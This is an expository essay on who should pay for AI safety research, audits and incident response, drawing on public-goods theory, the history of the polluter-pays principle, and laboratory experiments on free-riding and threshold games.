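# Who should pay for AI safety research and assurance

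## What has to be paid for, and three answers to who pays

The financing of AI safety concerns who pays to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make many of the decisions, but much of the benefit goes to rival companies, business customers, and members of the public who may never use the product. Economists studied the same mismatch in factory smoke, lighthouses and national defence long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

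### Research, assurance and incident response

The money has to cover three kinds of work. Safety research produces methods, such as training techniques that make a model behave as intended, tools for inspecting what happens inside it, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Assurance uses independent evaluations and audits to check whether a particular system or company meets stated safety requirements. Incident response covers stopping the system after something goes wrong, tracing the cause, warning the people at risk, repairing the damage and compensating victims.

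Research results spread to rivals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that economists consistently find more of this spillover with intangible assets such as algorithms than with other assets, and safety research is mostly intangible. It also has high upfront costs. The laboratory that first makes a method work pays for the failed attempts, and competitors can then learn the method from the paper without that expense. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, grants that much safety research consists of small improvements to established techniques, which firms have refined extensively for their own products. But Trout strongly suspects that companies undersupply exploratory research. Nobody has measured the shortfall directly, but this inference from the general economics of research seems sound.

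An evaluation of one firm's model informs many others, including hospitals choosing between products, insurers setting premiums, regulators, and rivals whose models may have the same flaw. They need it because developers know things that outsiders do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists examples such as the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Readers who cannot check a finding have to trust the evaluator, so who pays the evaluator affects how far they can rely on the finding.

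Incidents are difficult to pay for because the money is needed immediately. Unlike a research programme, which can wait for next year's budget, a hospital whose network an AI agent has just disabled cannot wait for a court to divide the bill. Either the money is set aside beforehand or somebody advances it and tries to recover it later. Recovering it may be hard because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility.

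### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produced it. Factory smoke is the usual negative example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a positive one, a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the neighbour's orchard. A company that sells an AI image generator does not bear the distress of a person whose face a user puts into a fake pornographic picture. Because that cost does not appear in its accounts, the company has too little reason to spend money preventing it. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

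The argument has limits. Even *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early paper that expected companies to under-invest in reducing negative externalities, says that firms have a reason to supply safe products if customers want them and can recognise them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider and several competing firms that build on its system, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because it captures only part of the gain that its spending creates. The model covers small errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. We should therefore expect the market to supply safety tolerably well where the paying customer suffers the harm and notices it, and badly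 where strangers suffer the harm or rivals get the benefit.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. National defence is the standard example. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to free-ride, or leave others to pay. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) called the safety of AI systems a public good and warned that developers would free-ride on one another's safety-enhancing training data.

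Some safety work fits the label "public good" better than the rest. A published method for detecting deception in models is close to a pure public good. If the company that invented the method keeps it secret, it is an ordinary commercial asset. An evaluation report available only to subscribers is what economists call a club good, because many people can read it at once but its owner can exclude others. Paul Samuelson formalised the theory of public goods in 1954. A year later, as Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*, he conceded to critics that his pure public good was an extreme case and that many real government activities were blends. Who pays for AI safety research partly determines how public it is, because a company can usually decide whether to publish research it pays for, while a public funder can make publication a condition of the grant.

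### Three principles

Under *polluter pays*, the party whose activity creates a risk or harm bears the cost of preventing, checking or repairing it. The moral argument is that someone who profits from a hazardous activity should not leave the neighbours to make it safe. The economic argument is that a polluter who must pay for the harm will reduce it wherever that is cheaper than paying. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) describes the remedy that most economists had drawn from the work of Arthur Pigou, which was to make a factory owner liable for the damage from smoke or to tax the smoke by an amount equal to the damage. The OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, later adopted the principle for pollution. Its weakness is that somebody must identify the polluter, who must still be able to pay.

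Under *beneficiary pays*, those who gain from the protection or the information bear its cost. This is fair in the way an ordinary purchase is fair, since people pay for what they get and, ideally, no more than it is worth to them. Suppliers can also judge from people's willingness to pay whether the work is worth doing. British lighthouses were often funded this way. Ships paid light dues when they called at a port, because nobody could collect a toll from a ship passing at sea. The moral objection is that when the benefit is protection from somebody else's hazard, potential victims have to buy their own safety.

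Under *public funding*, the government pays from general taxation, regardless of who caused the risk or gains from reducing it. The economic reason, which Adam Smith gave in 1776, is that some works greatly benefit society but could never earn enough to repay an individual who undertook them. The other reason is independence, since an inspector on a public salary has no fee to lose by displeasing a company. But governments have interests of their own, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that they increasingly regard AI development as economically and strategically important. A ministry that wants a national champion may not welcome a bad test result either. Taxes also discourage some work and investment, so raising 100 costs the economy somewhat more than 100. And a ministry that gives the results away can't use sales to judge how much to buy.

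### A worked example

Suppose a safety research project costs 100. Its results would be worth 30 to each of five developers and 200 to the public, a total of 350.

No developer will fund the project alone, because it would spend 100 to gain 30 and lose 70. The five should fund it together, even if they care nothing for the public, because their joint gain is 150. If each pays 20, each comes out 10 ahead. But if four have already committed, the fifth gains 10 by joining and 30 by staying out. If nobody has, the first to commit loses 70. Each developer does better by holding back whatever the others do, so the project fails although all five would have preferred it to go ahead. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of how acting in one's own interest can leave everyone worse off.

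The five developers could do better by agreeing that nobody pays unless the pledges cover the whole cost. Four of them could then pay 25 each and still gain 5 apiece, but three would each have to pay more than 33 for something worth 30 to them. At most one developer can therefore avoid paying, and each would like to be that one. In experiments, people free-ride less than this reasoning predicts, but they still contribute too little.

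Samuelson's condition gives the general rule for how much of a public good a society should supply. For a private good, each buyer continues until the last unit is worth its price to that buyer. Many people use the same unit of a public good at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB is the marginal benefit, the value to one person of one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of supplying it. In *Allocation and Distribution*, Bergstrom (2002) credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with seeing this before Samuelson. Bergstrom adds that the right quantity generally depends on how income is distributed, since what people will give up for a public good depends on what they have.

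An all-or-nothing project should be funded if its total benefit exceeds its cost, and here 350 exceeds 100. Suppose a second project also costs 100 but is worth only 10 to each of the five developers and 80 to the public. Its total benefit is 130, so society should fund it too. A third project at the same cost, worth 5 to each developer and 40 to the public, should not be funded, because its total benefit is only 65. A consortium of the developers would refuse the second project because their joint gain from it is only 50, so even perfect cooperation within the industry would fund one project too few.

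For the first project, the three principles would send out these bills, if the developers share any industry charge equally and "beneficiary pays" means payment in proportion to benefit:

| Principle | Each developer pays | The public pays | Each developer's net gain | The public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | 20 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Beneficiary pays | 8.6 | 57.1 | 21.4 | 142.9 |
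| Public funding | 0 | 100 | 30 | 100 |

The choice of principle divides the surplus, which is 250 in every row, leaving aside the cost of raising taxes. In practice, it also affects whether the project happens. Proportional charging requires somebody to know the figures 30 and 200, and the people who know them have a reason to understate them. A developer that reported a benefit of 10 instead of 30 would cut its bill from 8.6 to about 3. If every payer, including the public, reported only a fifth of the true value, the reported total would be 70, less than the cost, and a worthwhile project would appear not to be worth funding. Samuelson wrote in his 1954 paper that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", as quoted in Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017).

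Liability, the legal form of polluter pays, makes the industry bear the public's losses but does not stop developers from free-riding on one another. Suppose the public's benefit of 200 consists entirely of avoided harm, and the courts would make the five developers pay for that harm in equal shares. The project then saves each developer a further 40, which raises its value to each to 70. That is still less than the 100 it costs, so no developer funds it alone.

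*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that under liability only the developers need to coordinate, instead of countless potential victims. It proposes a mixed arrangement in which the government adds to whatever the developers contribute. The formula, quadratic finance, sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave 4 each, the total would be (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, of which the government would supply 80. If one developer gave 20 alone, the government would add nothing. The formula rewards breadth of support, which is some evidence that a result is useful to more than one firm.

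### When the assignment of the bill matters

Coase's paper contains the best-known argument that it may not matter much who has to pay. A rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops. With two steers in the herd, the farmer loses $3 worth of crops a year, and with three steers, $6. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs the rancher $3 in damages. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that $3. The third steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd is the same size under both rules, and only the distribution of income differs. Coase also argued that the rancher is not simply the wrongdoer, because protecting the crops harms the rancher, and that the economic problem is to avoid the more serious harm.

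All of this assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Coase called that assumption very unrealistic, because a real bargain requires finding the other party, negotiating terms, drawing up a contract, and checking that everyone keeps to it. When those costs exceed the gain from a deal, no deal happens, and the outcome depends on whom the law initially requires to pay. Coase expected this particularly when many people are involved, as with smoke over a city.

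AI risk resembles the smoke much more than the cattle. If the unit in the example is a million dollars and the public is 200 million people, each person's stake in the project is one dollar, which is less than it would cost them to read the contract. Most of them do not know whether they will be victims, and the developers hold the information the public would need to decide what to ask for. Bargaining among the five developers is more plausible, but they are competitors, and Trout lists mistrust and antitrust law among the obstacles. Because the parties will not bargain their way out of a bad assignment, the assignment matters a great deal.

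Even so, the party that is charged may not be the one that bears the cost. Economists use "incidence" to mean who bears a cost after prices, wages and profits have adjusted. Trout sees no reason to believe that AI developers would absorb the costs of an accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation, when they could pass them on to consumers. In Tsoy's model, a fee for each unit of text that the AI system processes raises the cost of every sale, so firms produce less and charge more, whereas a flat fee reduces profit without changing prices. The model's demand equations imply that if five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a $1 rise in every firm's unit cost raises the price by 75 cents. A safety levy on usage could therefore work as an incentive, by making risky products more expensive so that people buy fewer of them, but customers would pay most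 of the levy.

Coase concluded that satisfactory views on policy could come only from patient study of how markets, firms and governments handle harmful effects in practice. For any arrangement that finances research, checking or repair, that study means asking who was meant to pay, who did pay, how much work the money bought, and how honest the results were.

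## Pollution control: who has borne the cost

For more than fifty years, governments have tried to make polluters pay, which is long enough to compare the principle with what happened. The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) traces the first international version of the principle to the organisation's May 1972 recommendation to its member governments. Under the recommendation, polluters were to bear the cost of the prevention and control measures that public authorities decided on to keep the environment "in an acceptable state", and the prices of their products were to reflect that cost.

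### What the polluter had to pay for

The OECD was worried about trade as well as the environment. If one country bought filters for its steelworks and another made its steelworks buy their own, the subsidised steel would be cheaper without being made more efficiently. The 1972 principle was therefore mainly a rule against subsidies. A company could comply by buying its own filter and owed no further payment. But it could not pay a fee and carry on polluting, because the principle assumed that a regulator would set a limit and the company would keep to it.

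Under the 1972 rule, neighbours still bore any damage that the limit allowed. Suppose a factory does €50 million of damage a year, and the authorities require equipment that costs €10 million a year and cuts the damage to €15 million. The factory pays €10 million for the equipment, and the people living nearby bear the remaining €15 million of damage. If the factory also had to pay for that damage, through a tax or compensation, its total bill would be €25 million. The factory's bill under the rule also depends on how much pollution control the authorities require. A government that required no safety testing of AI models could comply with the rule without charging developers anything, as long as it did not subsidise them.

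Over the next three decades the principle widened from preventing pollution towards paying for the damage it caused. In 1989 the OECD extended it to accidents at hazardous installations, where the operator was to pay for reasonable measures to prevent accidental pollution and to control it afterwards. These measures did not include compensation for victims' economic losses. Authorities would normally fund their own prevention work from the general budget, but they could charge a particular site for detailed inspections, an emergency plan or special response equipment. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments went further and agreed that the polluter should in principle bear "the cost of pollution". A Belgian law of 1999 on the marine environment made the polluter pay to repair any damage. Other countries kept the narrower version. A French law of 1995 mentioned only the costs of preventing,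 reducing and controlling pollution, and the OECD noted in 2002 that no binding international instrument gave the wider principle a clear and precise basis.

### The exceptions

The 1972 recommendation already allowed exceptions for transitional periods, and in 1974 the OECD spelled out when governments could help polluters with the cost. They could assist industries that would otherwise face severe difficulties when strict rules came in quickly, and they could support experiments with new pollution-control technology. Aid given for regional development could also incidentally cover pollution control. Any assistance with pollution control was to go only to the areas or plants that needed it, for a period fixed in advance, and without significantly distorting trade.

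The European Community took about 25 years to end a subsidy meant to ease companies into new pollution rules. The European Commission let governments pay up to 45 per cent of a company's pollution-control investment in 1975–76, 30 per cent in 1977–78 and 15 per cent in 1979–80. It did not reduce the ceiling to zero until the end of 2000.

The exception for new technology has a better justification, since the results of pollution-control research spill over to competitors, like those of AI safety research. The OECD accepts that subsidies are sometimes needed to correct the resulting undersupply. Governments used the exception to support work in areas including renewable energy, electric vehicles and recycling, though the subsidies were generally small in total. The distinction carries over to AI reasonably well. It is consistent to believe that developers should pay for the tests regulators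 require of them and that taxpayers should fund research into better tests.

The OECD did not define "polluter" in the 1970s, because the term seemed obviously to mean whoever controlled the polluting activity. In 1975 the European Commission took the more flexible view that the charge could fall at whichever point in the chain was best administratively and economically, and did most to improve the environment. For waste, for example, that might be the product's manufacturer rather than the household that threw it away. This flexibility makes the polluter-pays principle much easier to apply, but it also means that calling a company "the polluter" can be as much a decision about whom to charge as a finding about who did the harm.

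### How far Europe has applied it

The OECD reviewed 31 countries between 1992 and 2001 and concluded that governments applied the no-subsidy version very widely. It added that this conclusion might need revising, because national and local budgets still contained various subsidies for pollution control.

The EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, later took a less favourable view. Its special report 12/2021, *The Polluter Pays Principle*, found that EU environmental policies applied the principle to varying degrees and covered it incompletely, and that the EU budget sometimes paid for clean-ups that polluters should have funded. The audit covered industrial pollution, waste, water and soil, according to Agence Europe's *Polluter pays principle too often morphs into taxpayer pays principle*. The Court had covered energy and climate in other reports.

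Abnett (2021), reporting for Reuters, writes that the auditors looked at 42 clean-up projects and that in some cases the law did not require companies to clean up their own pollution. The auditors' press release, *European taxpayers too often have to pay instead of polluters*, reports nearly three million potentially contaminated sites in the EU, so 42 projects are too few to show what share of the total cost taxpayers bear. But they are enough to show that writing the polluter-pays principle into the EU's founding treaties does not ensure that polluters pay. Old contamination is especially hard to charge for because the company responsible may no longer exist, a problem the United States met on a large scale under its Superfund law. Current pollution is easier to charge for if somebody measures it honestly, which was in doubt in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own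 pollution auditors.

Companies' support for pollution charges has also depended on how governments spent the money. According to the OECD, European polluters supported the charges while governments reserved the proceeds for removing pollution and helping polluters to remove it, which returned the money to polluters as a group. They stopped supporting the charges once these became ordinary taxes. An AI safety levy would probably meet less resistance if developers could see it paying for methods they use. The drawback is that an industry that expects its money back will want a say in how it is spent.

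### American taxpayers and city sewage

In the same year as the OECD's recommendation, the United States passed the Clean Water Act, under which the federal government gave cities grants to improve their sewage works. On the OECD's principle, the homes and businesses connected to the sewer would have paid through treatment charges. Keiser and Shapiro (2017), in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, put the expenditure associated with the grants at $650 billion, out of more than $1 trillion that government and industry had spent on reducing water pollution since 1972.

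To measure the grants' effect, Keiser and Shapiro gathered some 50 million measurements of water pollution at 240,000 places and modelled how the country's rivers flow into one another. They linked these to records of more than 35,000 grants, which took several freedom-of-information requests and years of work, according to Iowa State University's *Keiser: Two new studies shed light on impacts of the CWA*. Because a river might be cleaner after a grant for other reasons, such as a factory closing, the two economists compared the change in pollution downstream of a sewage works with the change upstream, across many plants. If pollution fell by 5 units upstream and 12 units downstream, for instance, they would attribute a fall of 7 units to the grant.

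Keiser and Shapiro's later review, *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century* (2019), reports that the grants reduced pollution significantly for 25 miles downstream and that the improvement lasted 30 years. Making one mile of river fit for fishing for one year cost about $1.5 million in 2014 dollars.

A city that receives a federal grant can cut its own sewage budget by the same amount, so that the grant only shifts the cost from local to national taxpayers. Keiser and Shapiro found little of this, and the federal money mostly funded additional work. Their finding is relevant to public grants for AI safety research, because AI companies could also use a grant to replace research they would have paid for themselves. The risk is greater with a company that has a profitable product and an existing safety team, because it has more of its own spending to withdraw than a city does.

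It is much less clear whether the work was worth the money. If people value a cleaner river, homes near it should become more expensive. Home values did rise, but only by about a quarter of what the grants cost. One way to apply the beneficiary-pays principle would have been to charge nearby homeowners the amount they gained, but that would have left about three-quarters of the bill unpaid.

Other evaluations have reached similar conclusions. Keiser, Kling and Shapiro (2018) reviewed about 20 of them in *The Low but Uncertain Measured Benefits of US Water Quality Policy*, and in the median study the benefits were 37 per cent of the costs. Such a low ratio is unusual for American regulation. In Keiser and Shapiro's 2019 review of federal rules from 1992 to 2017, estimated total benefits were about 12 times total costs for air pollution and nearly 5 times for drinking water, but only 0.79 times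 for rivers and lakes.

Measured benefits seem to have fallen short of costs whether taxpayers or polluters paid, so it would be a mistake to blame these figures on public funding. In 2004, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency required meat and poultry plants to treat their waste water better at their own expense. The agency expected this to cost $42–58 million a year and to produce benefits of $2.6 million, but the rule still took effect.

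These studies probably miss many of the benefits. Many leave out health because they assume that drinking-water plants remove any pollution. Flynn and Marcus (2021), in *A Watershed Moment*, tested this with a similar upstream–downstream comparison and found that the grants increased average birth weight by 8 grams, a small health benefit per baby that the standard accounts omit. House prices near a river also don't capture what people elsewhere would pay to keep the Great Lakes clean. The Environmental Protection Agency once estimated such values at a sixth of the value to people who use the water. That estimate is shaky, but adding a sixth would raise a benefit–cost ratio of 0.25 only to 0.29. Keiser and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't settle whether the regulations cost more than they are worth or the studies undercount their benefits. After half a century and well over a trillion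 dollars of spending, economists still do not know whether the marginal dollar was well spent, and the absence of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than clean water.

There is better evidence that polluters respond when they have to pay. Keiser and Shapiro cite a study by Shimshack and Ward (2008), who followed about 250 paper mills in 28 states over 14 years. After a plant was fined, reported emissions of two common pollutants fell at that plant and at others in the same state. Farms, by contrast, have faced largely voluntary controls, and agricultural pollutants such as nitrates have not declined as most others have. Some of that difference must arise because runoff from a field is harder to monitor than discharge from a pipe. This also makes farms harder to charge, because it is hard to measure how much each one contributes.

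### Who bears the price of carbon

A polluter who does pay may recover the money from customers. The best evidence comes from electricity. Since 2005 the EU has required power plants to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and in the early years governments gave most of these permits away. Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant, in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (2014), studied Spanish generators' bids in the wholesale market around the time the system began. When the cost of emissions rose by one euro, the electricity price rose by more than 80 cents on average.

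The paper attributes this high figure to two features of the market. Buyers hardly reduce their electricity use when the price rises, so generators have little reason to absorb the cost. Generators also submit new bids continually, so changing a price costs them almost nothing. AI developers might find it harder to pass on a safety levy. If the levy covered only a few developers, their customers could move to a rival that did not pay it, and those developers would have to accept lower profits or lose business. If it covered every developer, we should expect something closer to the Spanish result.

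It may seem odd that generators charged customers for permits they had received for nothing. The reason is that a permit used to cover emissions is a permit the company can no longer sell. Suppose permits trade at €20 and the plant that sets the market price emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour. Each megawatt-hour then uses up €10 worth of permits, and at 80 per cent pass-through the price rises by €8. Customers pay the extra €8 whether the government gave the permits away or auctioned them. With free permits, the generator keeps the €8 as a windfall. With auctioned permits, it pays €10, recovers €8 and is €2 worse off, while the government has €10 to spend. (A nuclear plant, which needs no permits, gains €8 either way.)

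Free permits still discourage pollution, because a company that cuts its emissions by a tonne can sell a permit. But they don't make the polluter poorer, so a scheme that gives permits away can satisfy the economic argument for the polluter-pays principle but not the moral one. Some people have proposed permits for AI computing power, and the designers of such a scheme would also have to choose between giving permits away and auctioning them.

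### Charging drug and cosmetics makers for sewage treatment

The EU's revised urban wastewater directive, adopted in November 2024, tries more directly to shift the cost of pollution to the producers. Ordinary sewage treatment leaves traces of medicines, cosmetics and other chemicals in the water. The directive requires the largest sewage works, and some smaller ones whose discharge poses a risk, to add a treatment stage that removes these traces, phased in by 2045. Producers of human medicines and cosmetics must pay at least 80 per cent of the cost of building and running this extra stage.

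Charging the manufacturer is strange under the OECD's original idea of a polluter, because the manufacturer does not control what enters the sewer; a patient swallows the drug and excretes part of it. But nobody could sensibly bill patients for each tablet, and patients cannot make the molecule break down faster. The manufacturer has some influence over that, so the directive links each producer's contribution to the quantity and hazard of its substances, and exempts products that biodegrade rapidly. It is doubtful how strong this incentive will be. A shampoo maker can often change an ingredient, but the maker of an established diabetes drug can't redesign it without creating a different drug.

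The European Commission estimated that the extra treatment would cost about €1.2 billion a year. The pharmaceutical industry argues that it would cost several times more. In early 2025 drug and cosmetics companies and their trade associations challenged the payment rule in the EU's General Court, and Poland brought a separate case before the Court of Justice. The companies object that other products also leave residues in sewage, so charging two industries nearly the whole cost is discriminatory and breaches the polluter-pays principle. The Commission answers that medicines and cosmetics account for most of the toxic load that makes the extra treatment necessary.

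Charging every source in proportion to its contribution would be fairer, but it would require measuring each chemical and arguing with each industry that sells it. Charging only the two largest groups is cheaper to administer, but it lets smaller contributors avoid paying. The 80 per cent floor partly allows for this, since governments can cover up to a fifth of the cost from other sources.

The timetable adopted in 2024 gave governments until 31 July 2027 to write the directive into national law, with producers' responsibility to follow by the end of 2028. On that schedule, producers will not have received their first bills by late 2026, so the effect on prices is still a forecast. Medicine prices are likely to respond differently from electricity prices, because many European governments control what drug companies may charge. A company selling a cheap generic at a fixed price can't easily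 add the cost of sewage treatment to it, and the industry has warned that some products would leave the market. Where prices can rise, the buyer is often a public health system, so taxpayers would pay part of a charge meant to spare them.

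## Experiments on free-riding

A pollution charge is compulsory, but a shared good depends on voluntary contributions when no law makes anyone pay for it. Economists have spent decades measuring such contributions in laboratory experiments. Most of the participants are students and the sums are small, but an experimenter can change one rule at a time and see how contributions change, which nobody can do with the AI industry.

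### The public-goods game

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the standard version. Each of four players receives 20 tokens, worth real money, and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who gave nothing. If the players give g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄, player 1 ends up with:

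20 − g₁ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

A player who gives one token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, whatever the others do. A selfish player therefore keeps everything. But the group receives 1.6 tokens for each one given, so if all four give everything they finish with 32 each, against 20 each if nobody gives. A player does best as the only free-rider, finishing with 44 while the three who gave everything get 24.

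Economists call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return. In the earlier example, a project costing 100 was worth 30 to each of the five AI developers, a return of 0.3 per unit spent.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 experiments. In the first rounds, players typically contributed between 40 and 60 per cent of what they had. In the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the rest gave almost nothing.

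To find out why giving declines, Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 Zurich students to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average amount, from 0 to 20 tokens, that the other three players might give. A die roll then determined which student's table in each group would count for real money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to give to build a reputation.

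Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Another 14 per cent roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave progressively less. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, later found a similar split, with 55 per cent conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free-riders.

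This mixture is enough to produce the decline. Suppose three players each give whatever the other three gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 12 tokens, each sees the others giving 12, 12 and 0, an average of 8, and drops to 8. Over the next three rounds they drop to 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4. One free-rider has reduced their giving by about 80%, even though none of the three is selfish. Real groups also include many people who want to give a little less than others do, and Fischbacher and Gächter traced the decline to them. If developers behaved similarly, generous pledges in the first year of a voluntary safety fund would be a poor guide to its income in the fifth.

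The evidence that small groups, such as the handful of frontier developers, free-ride less than large ones is weaker than one might expect. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew, but that increasing the number of members alone did not have the same effect. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac et al.) then tested groups of 4 to 100 people. With the return fixed at 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible outcome than groups of 4 and 10 did, according to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. With a return of 0.75, size made no significant difference. So the small number of frontier developers helps mainly if it gives each of them a large share of the benefit.

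Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups. Players contributed more when the return on contributions was higher, when they could communicate, and when groups kept the same members throughout. They contributed less when they started with unequal amounts and when they had taken part in such experiments before. The effect of experience is a little discouraging, because the people who run AI companies are presumably more like experienced players than first-year students.

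### Punishment and binding agreements

Fehr and Gächter showed players what everyone in their group had given after each round and let them pay to punish one another by reducing earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took all of them. A selfish player would never buy points, least of all when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, because any improvement in the target's behaviour would then benefit strangers.

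Players paid to punish others, mostly those who had given less than the average. In the reshuffled groups, the average contribution rose from 3.7 tokens without punishment to 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, it rose from 7.5 to 17, and in the final round 82.5 per cent of players gave all 20 tokens. Punishment destroys money, so groups at first earned less with it than without it. The groups that stayed together earned more with it from the fourth round onward, once the threat was credible and players seldom had to carry it out.

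AI developers could punish a rival that doesn't pay its share by criticising it publicly or keeping it out of a research-sharing arrangement. I don't expect these to work nearly as well as punishment points.

The laboratory players saw exactly how much each person contributed and could not tell who had punished them. A developer would know who had criticised it and could retaliate, and customers may give less weight to a competitor's complaint.

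A binding agreement avoids the need for players to police one another. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether players would create one voluntarily. In each of 20 rounds, four players with 20 points each said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to give all their points. The willing players then voted, and the organisation formed only if all of them agreed. Its members split the 2-point cost of running it. Players who stayed out could give any amount.

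With a return of 0.4, three members are enough to make the organisation profitable for those who join. Each member would finish with 23.3 points instead of 20, while the outsider could give nothing and finish with 44. Players who cared only about their own earnings should therefore accept a three-member organisation, though each should prefer to be the outsider.

In practice, when exactly three players were willing to join, they formed the organisation only 23 per cent of the time, although refusing meant giving up a guaranteed gain. When all four were willing, they formed it 69 per cent of the time. Overall, players formed an organisation in 43 per cent of rounds, and 83 per cent of those organisations included everybody. The average contribution was 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in groups without that option. With a higher return of 0.65, players formed organisations more often, in 61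 per cent of the rounds in which anyone proposed one, but the gain in contributions over the whole experiment was not statistically significant.

On the earlier arithmetic, four of the five developers could fund the project at 25 each and come out 5 ahead, leaving the fifth to free-ride. But Kosfeld and colleagues' results suggest the four might well refuse, because they would resent paying for the fifth. A voluntary fund could therefore collapse if one major developer declines to join, even though it would still benefit the others. A levy that covers every developer removes that grievance.

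In an experiment reported in *State or nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2015), players voted on whether to use formal penalties or punish one another informally. They found the formal scheme less attractive when it carried an upfront charge. If governments want the industry to run its own fund, paying the initial administrative costs may be a cheap way to help.

### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

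In the games so far, each extra token does a little more good. But much of the concern about AI is about avoiding a disaster, and half of the effort needed to avoid one may achieve nothing. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game of this kind in 2008, with climate change in mind. Six players each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it did not, they risked losing it all. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts that only about half of the groups reached the target even when the chance of losing everything was 90 per cent. At 50 and 10 per cent, nearly all failed.

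Whether those failures were mistakes depends on the risk. A player who pays an equal share gives €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays and the risk is 10 per cent, each player keeps €36 on average, so it is sensible not to pay. At 50 per cent, both choices leave a player with €20 on average. At 90 per cent, a player in a group that gives nothing keeps only €4 on average, a fifth of what players keep by paying equal shares, yet half the groups still missed the target.

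Communication seems to help a great deal when everyone knows how much the group must contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Eight of the ten groups that played this version avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it.

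Uncertainty about the threshold had a very different effect. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average player pledged about 16 chips and bought about 8, and 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged. All 20 groups with an uncertain threshold suffered the loss, which had been certain for 16 of them and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four.

The reason is that an uncertain threshold makes each chip less decisive. If the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, that chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip within the range reduces the chance of the loss by only 1/R. It is then worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, and it costs €1. The two are equal when R is about 15.8, so cooperation should become much harder once the range is wider than that. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity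 of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction by comparing five ranges:

| Possible threshold, in chips | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 |

Even in the widest range, a chip that costs €1 is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group should keep buying.

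In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested whether better information partway through a game helps groups avoid catastrophe. The 240 participants played ten rounds, and the threshold could initially be anywhere from $0 to $240. A warning in round six that narrowed the range to $108–132 increased cooperation but did not reliably prevent the catastrophe. A warning that narrowed it only to $84–156 did not increase cooperation.

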